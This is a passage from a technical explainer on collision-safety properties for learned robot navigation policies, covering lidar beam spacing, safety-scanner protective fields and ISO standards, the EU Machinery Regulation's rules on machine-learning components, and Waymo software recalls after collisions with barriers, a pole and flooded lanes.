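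If each of the Turtlebot's seven lidar inputs were the shortest reading in a 30° sector of a scan as dense as the Stretch's, the network would still have nine inputs and be no larger to verify. The earlier collision guarantee for straight driving could then in theory cover posts about a millimetre across instead of 12.1 cm. The robot would have to brake at about 18.3 cm instead of 24 cm, and the corridor would have to be over 37 cm wide instead of 48 cm.

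An input would no longer show where in its sector the obstacle is, but that guarantee doesn't use the direction. The inputs would still shift by one place after a 30° turn, so the loop queries would work as before. The engineer would have to retrain the policy on the new inputs.

### The protective field of an industrial vehicle

Driverless trucks in factories and warehouses have long relied on a property over range readings. A safety laser scanner monitors an area around the vehicle called the protective field. If anything enters it, the scanner triggers a stop through a separate safety circuit, whatever the planner commands. Many vehicles also have a larger warning field in which they only slow down. In the notation used here, the rule is

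$$\big(\exists i:\; l_i\le L_i(v)\big)\;\rightarrow\;\text{stop},$$

where $l_i$ is the reading of beam $i$ and $L_i(v)$ is the edge of the field in that direction at speed $v$. The vehicle measures its speed and selects the matching field, whereas the seven-beam policy has to be safe without knowing its speed.

Several international standards govern this arrangement. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. IEC 61496-3 sets requirements for the scanner, which must monitor itself for faults and trigger a stop if it can no longer function. ISO 13855 specifies how far from a dangerous machine a sensor must detect an approaching person.

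The length of the field is the stopping distance, calculated as before, plus a margin for measurement error, worn brakes and similar effects. For example, suppose a truck travels at 1.2 m/s, its scanner and controls take 0.25 s to respond, and it brakes at 1 m/s². It covers 0.30 m before the brakes act and 0.72 m while braking. With a margin of 0.20 m, the field has to reach 1.22 m ahead. At half the speed, 0.53 m is enough, so a truck that slows down can pass through narrower places without stopping.

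This calculation counts only the truck's movement. ISO 13855 uses 1.6 m/s for a walking person, who would cover 2.32 m in the 1.45 seconds the truck needs to stop. To allow for someone walking towards the truck, the field would have to be 3.54 m long, almost three times the calculated length. With the shorter field, the truck stops before reaching a person who stands still, but it may still be moving when it meets someone who walks into its path.

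The scanner also has to detect a leg. ISO 3691-4 uses two test cylinders, one 7 cm across standing upright and one 20 cm across lying on the floor. The second forces the scanning plane below 20 cm. The table compares beam spacings for the upright cylinder, using half a degree as a typical spacing for a safety scanner:

| | Seven-beam policy (30°) | Stretch policy (18°) | Safety scanner (0.5°) |
|---|---|---|---|
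| Gap between beams at 1 m | 52 cm | 31 cm | 0.9 cm |
| Distance within which a beam must hit the 7 cm cylinder | 13.5 cm | 22 cm | 8 m |

The distances are measured from the lidar to the cylinder's centre. When the centre is 13.5 cm away, the cylinder's surface is 10 cm from the Turtlebot's lidar, but the corners of the robot's body extend 11.3 cm from the lidar. The seven-beam robot can therefore touch the cylinder before any beam is certain to hit it. A real scanner's protective range is much shorter than 8 m, partly because the scanner needs more than one hit to confirm an object.

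With such a scanner on board, the truck stops if the learned policy drives it at a detected obstacle, so the policy no longer has to prevent every collision. Verification would still be useful for finding policies that cause needless stops or get stuck at the edge of the scanner's field.

Researchers also build the same rule in software. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a filter that gradually reduces forward speed as an obstacle gets closer and sets it to zero at a critical distance. The filter uses raw lidar points and treats commands from a planner and a learned policy alike. The policy may deliberately steer the robot close to obstacles to leave more room for the person holding it, and the filter keeps the robot from hitting those obstacles. The filter lacks the certified hardware of a safety scanner.

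### What European law asks of learning systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery, including software. It defines a safety component as a part that serves a safety function, is sold separately, and isn't needed for the machine to work. A shield sold as a separate program could fit this definition, but a policy that steers the robot doesn't, because the robot can't navigate without it.

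One list in the regulation covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as quoted by IBF Solutions, and machinery with such systems built in. An outside body has to assess these products, according to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, which gives the example of an algorithm that keeps updating itself. It is debatable whether the wording covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. A manufacturer would probably avoid the question by leaving the safety function to a conventional scanner.

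The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules. EUROGIP adds that harmonised standards for AI under the regulation don't exist yet, so a manufacturer with an UNSAT answer has no agreed way to present it as evidence.

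### Collisions with chains, gates and a pole

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, has issued recalls that illustrate how a vehicle with good sensors can hit a stationary object. The recalls aren't evidence of whether finite safety properties work, because the taxis' software is far larger than the policies discussed here and nobody checked it against such properties.

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, lists seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024 and nine more between February and December 2024. Nobody was injured. The filing attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded, without separating the two. It gives no distance driven, so we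 can't calculate a collision rate.

More closely spaced beams aren't always enough to detect an obstacle. A chain across a driveway may be several metres long but only a centimetre or two thick, and it can hang at knee height. If a scanner measures in one horizontal plane 18 cm above the floor, even a thousand beams would all pass under the chain. A small robot may fit under it too, but a tall one would hit it, even if a verifier had returned UNSAT (no violation exists) for every property over those readings.

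An earlier recall of 672 vehicles followed a collision with a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the defect required a combination of several conditions. The map lacked a hard road edge in front of the pole, the pole stood in the vehicle's intended path with nothing else nearby to avoid, and the perception system gave it a low "damage score", which shows that a vehicle can detect an object and still treat it as harmless.

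A rule over raw distances doesn't rely on a damage score that could be wrong. It applies whenever the lidar measures a short distance to the pole. However, the vehicle also stops for a drifting plastic bag or a tuft of grass. Such stops may be acceptable for a slow warehouse truck but are dangerous in fast traffic.

Waymo's May 2026 recall covered vehicles that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A protective field wouldn't have helped, because flat water lies below the scanning plane and so doesn't shorten any reading. A safety property for this case would need a different sensor input in its precondition and an unsafe output condition that includes driving on at any speed.
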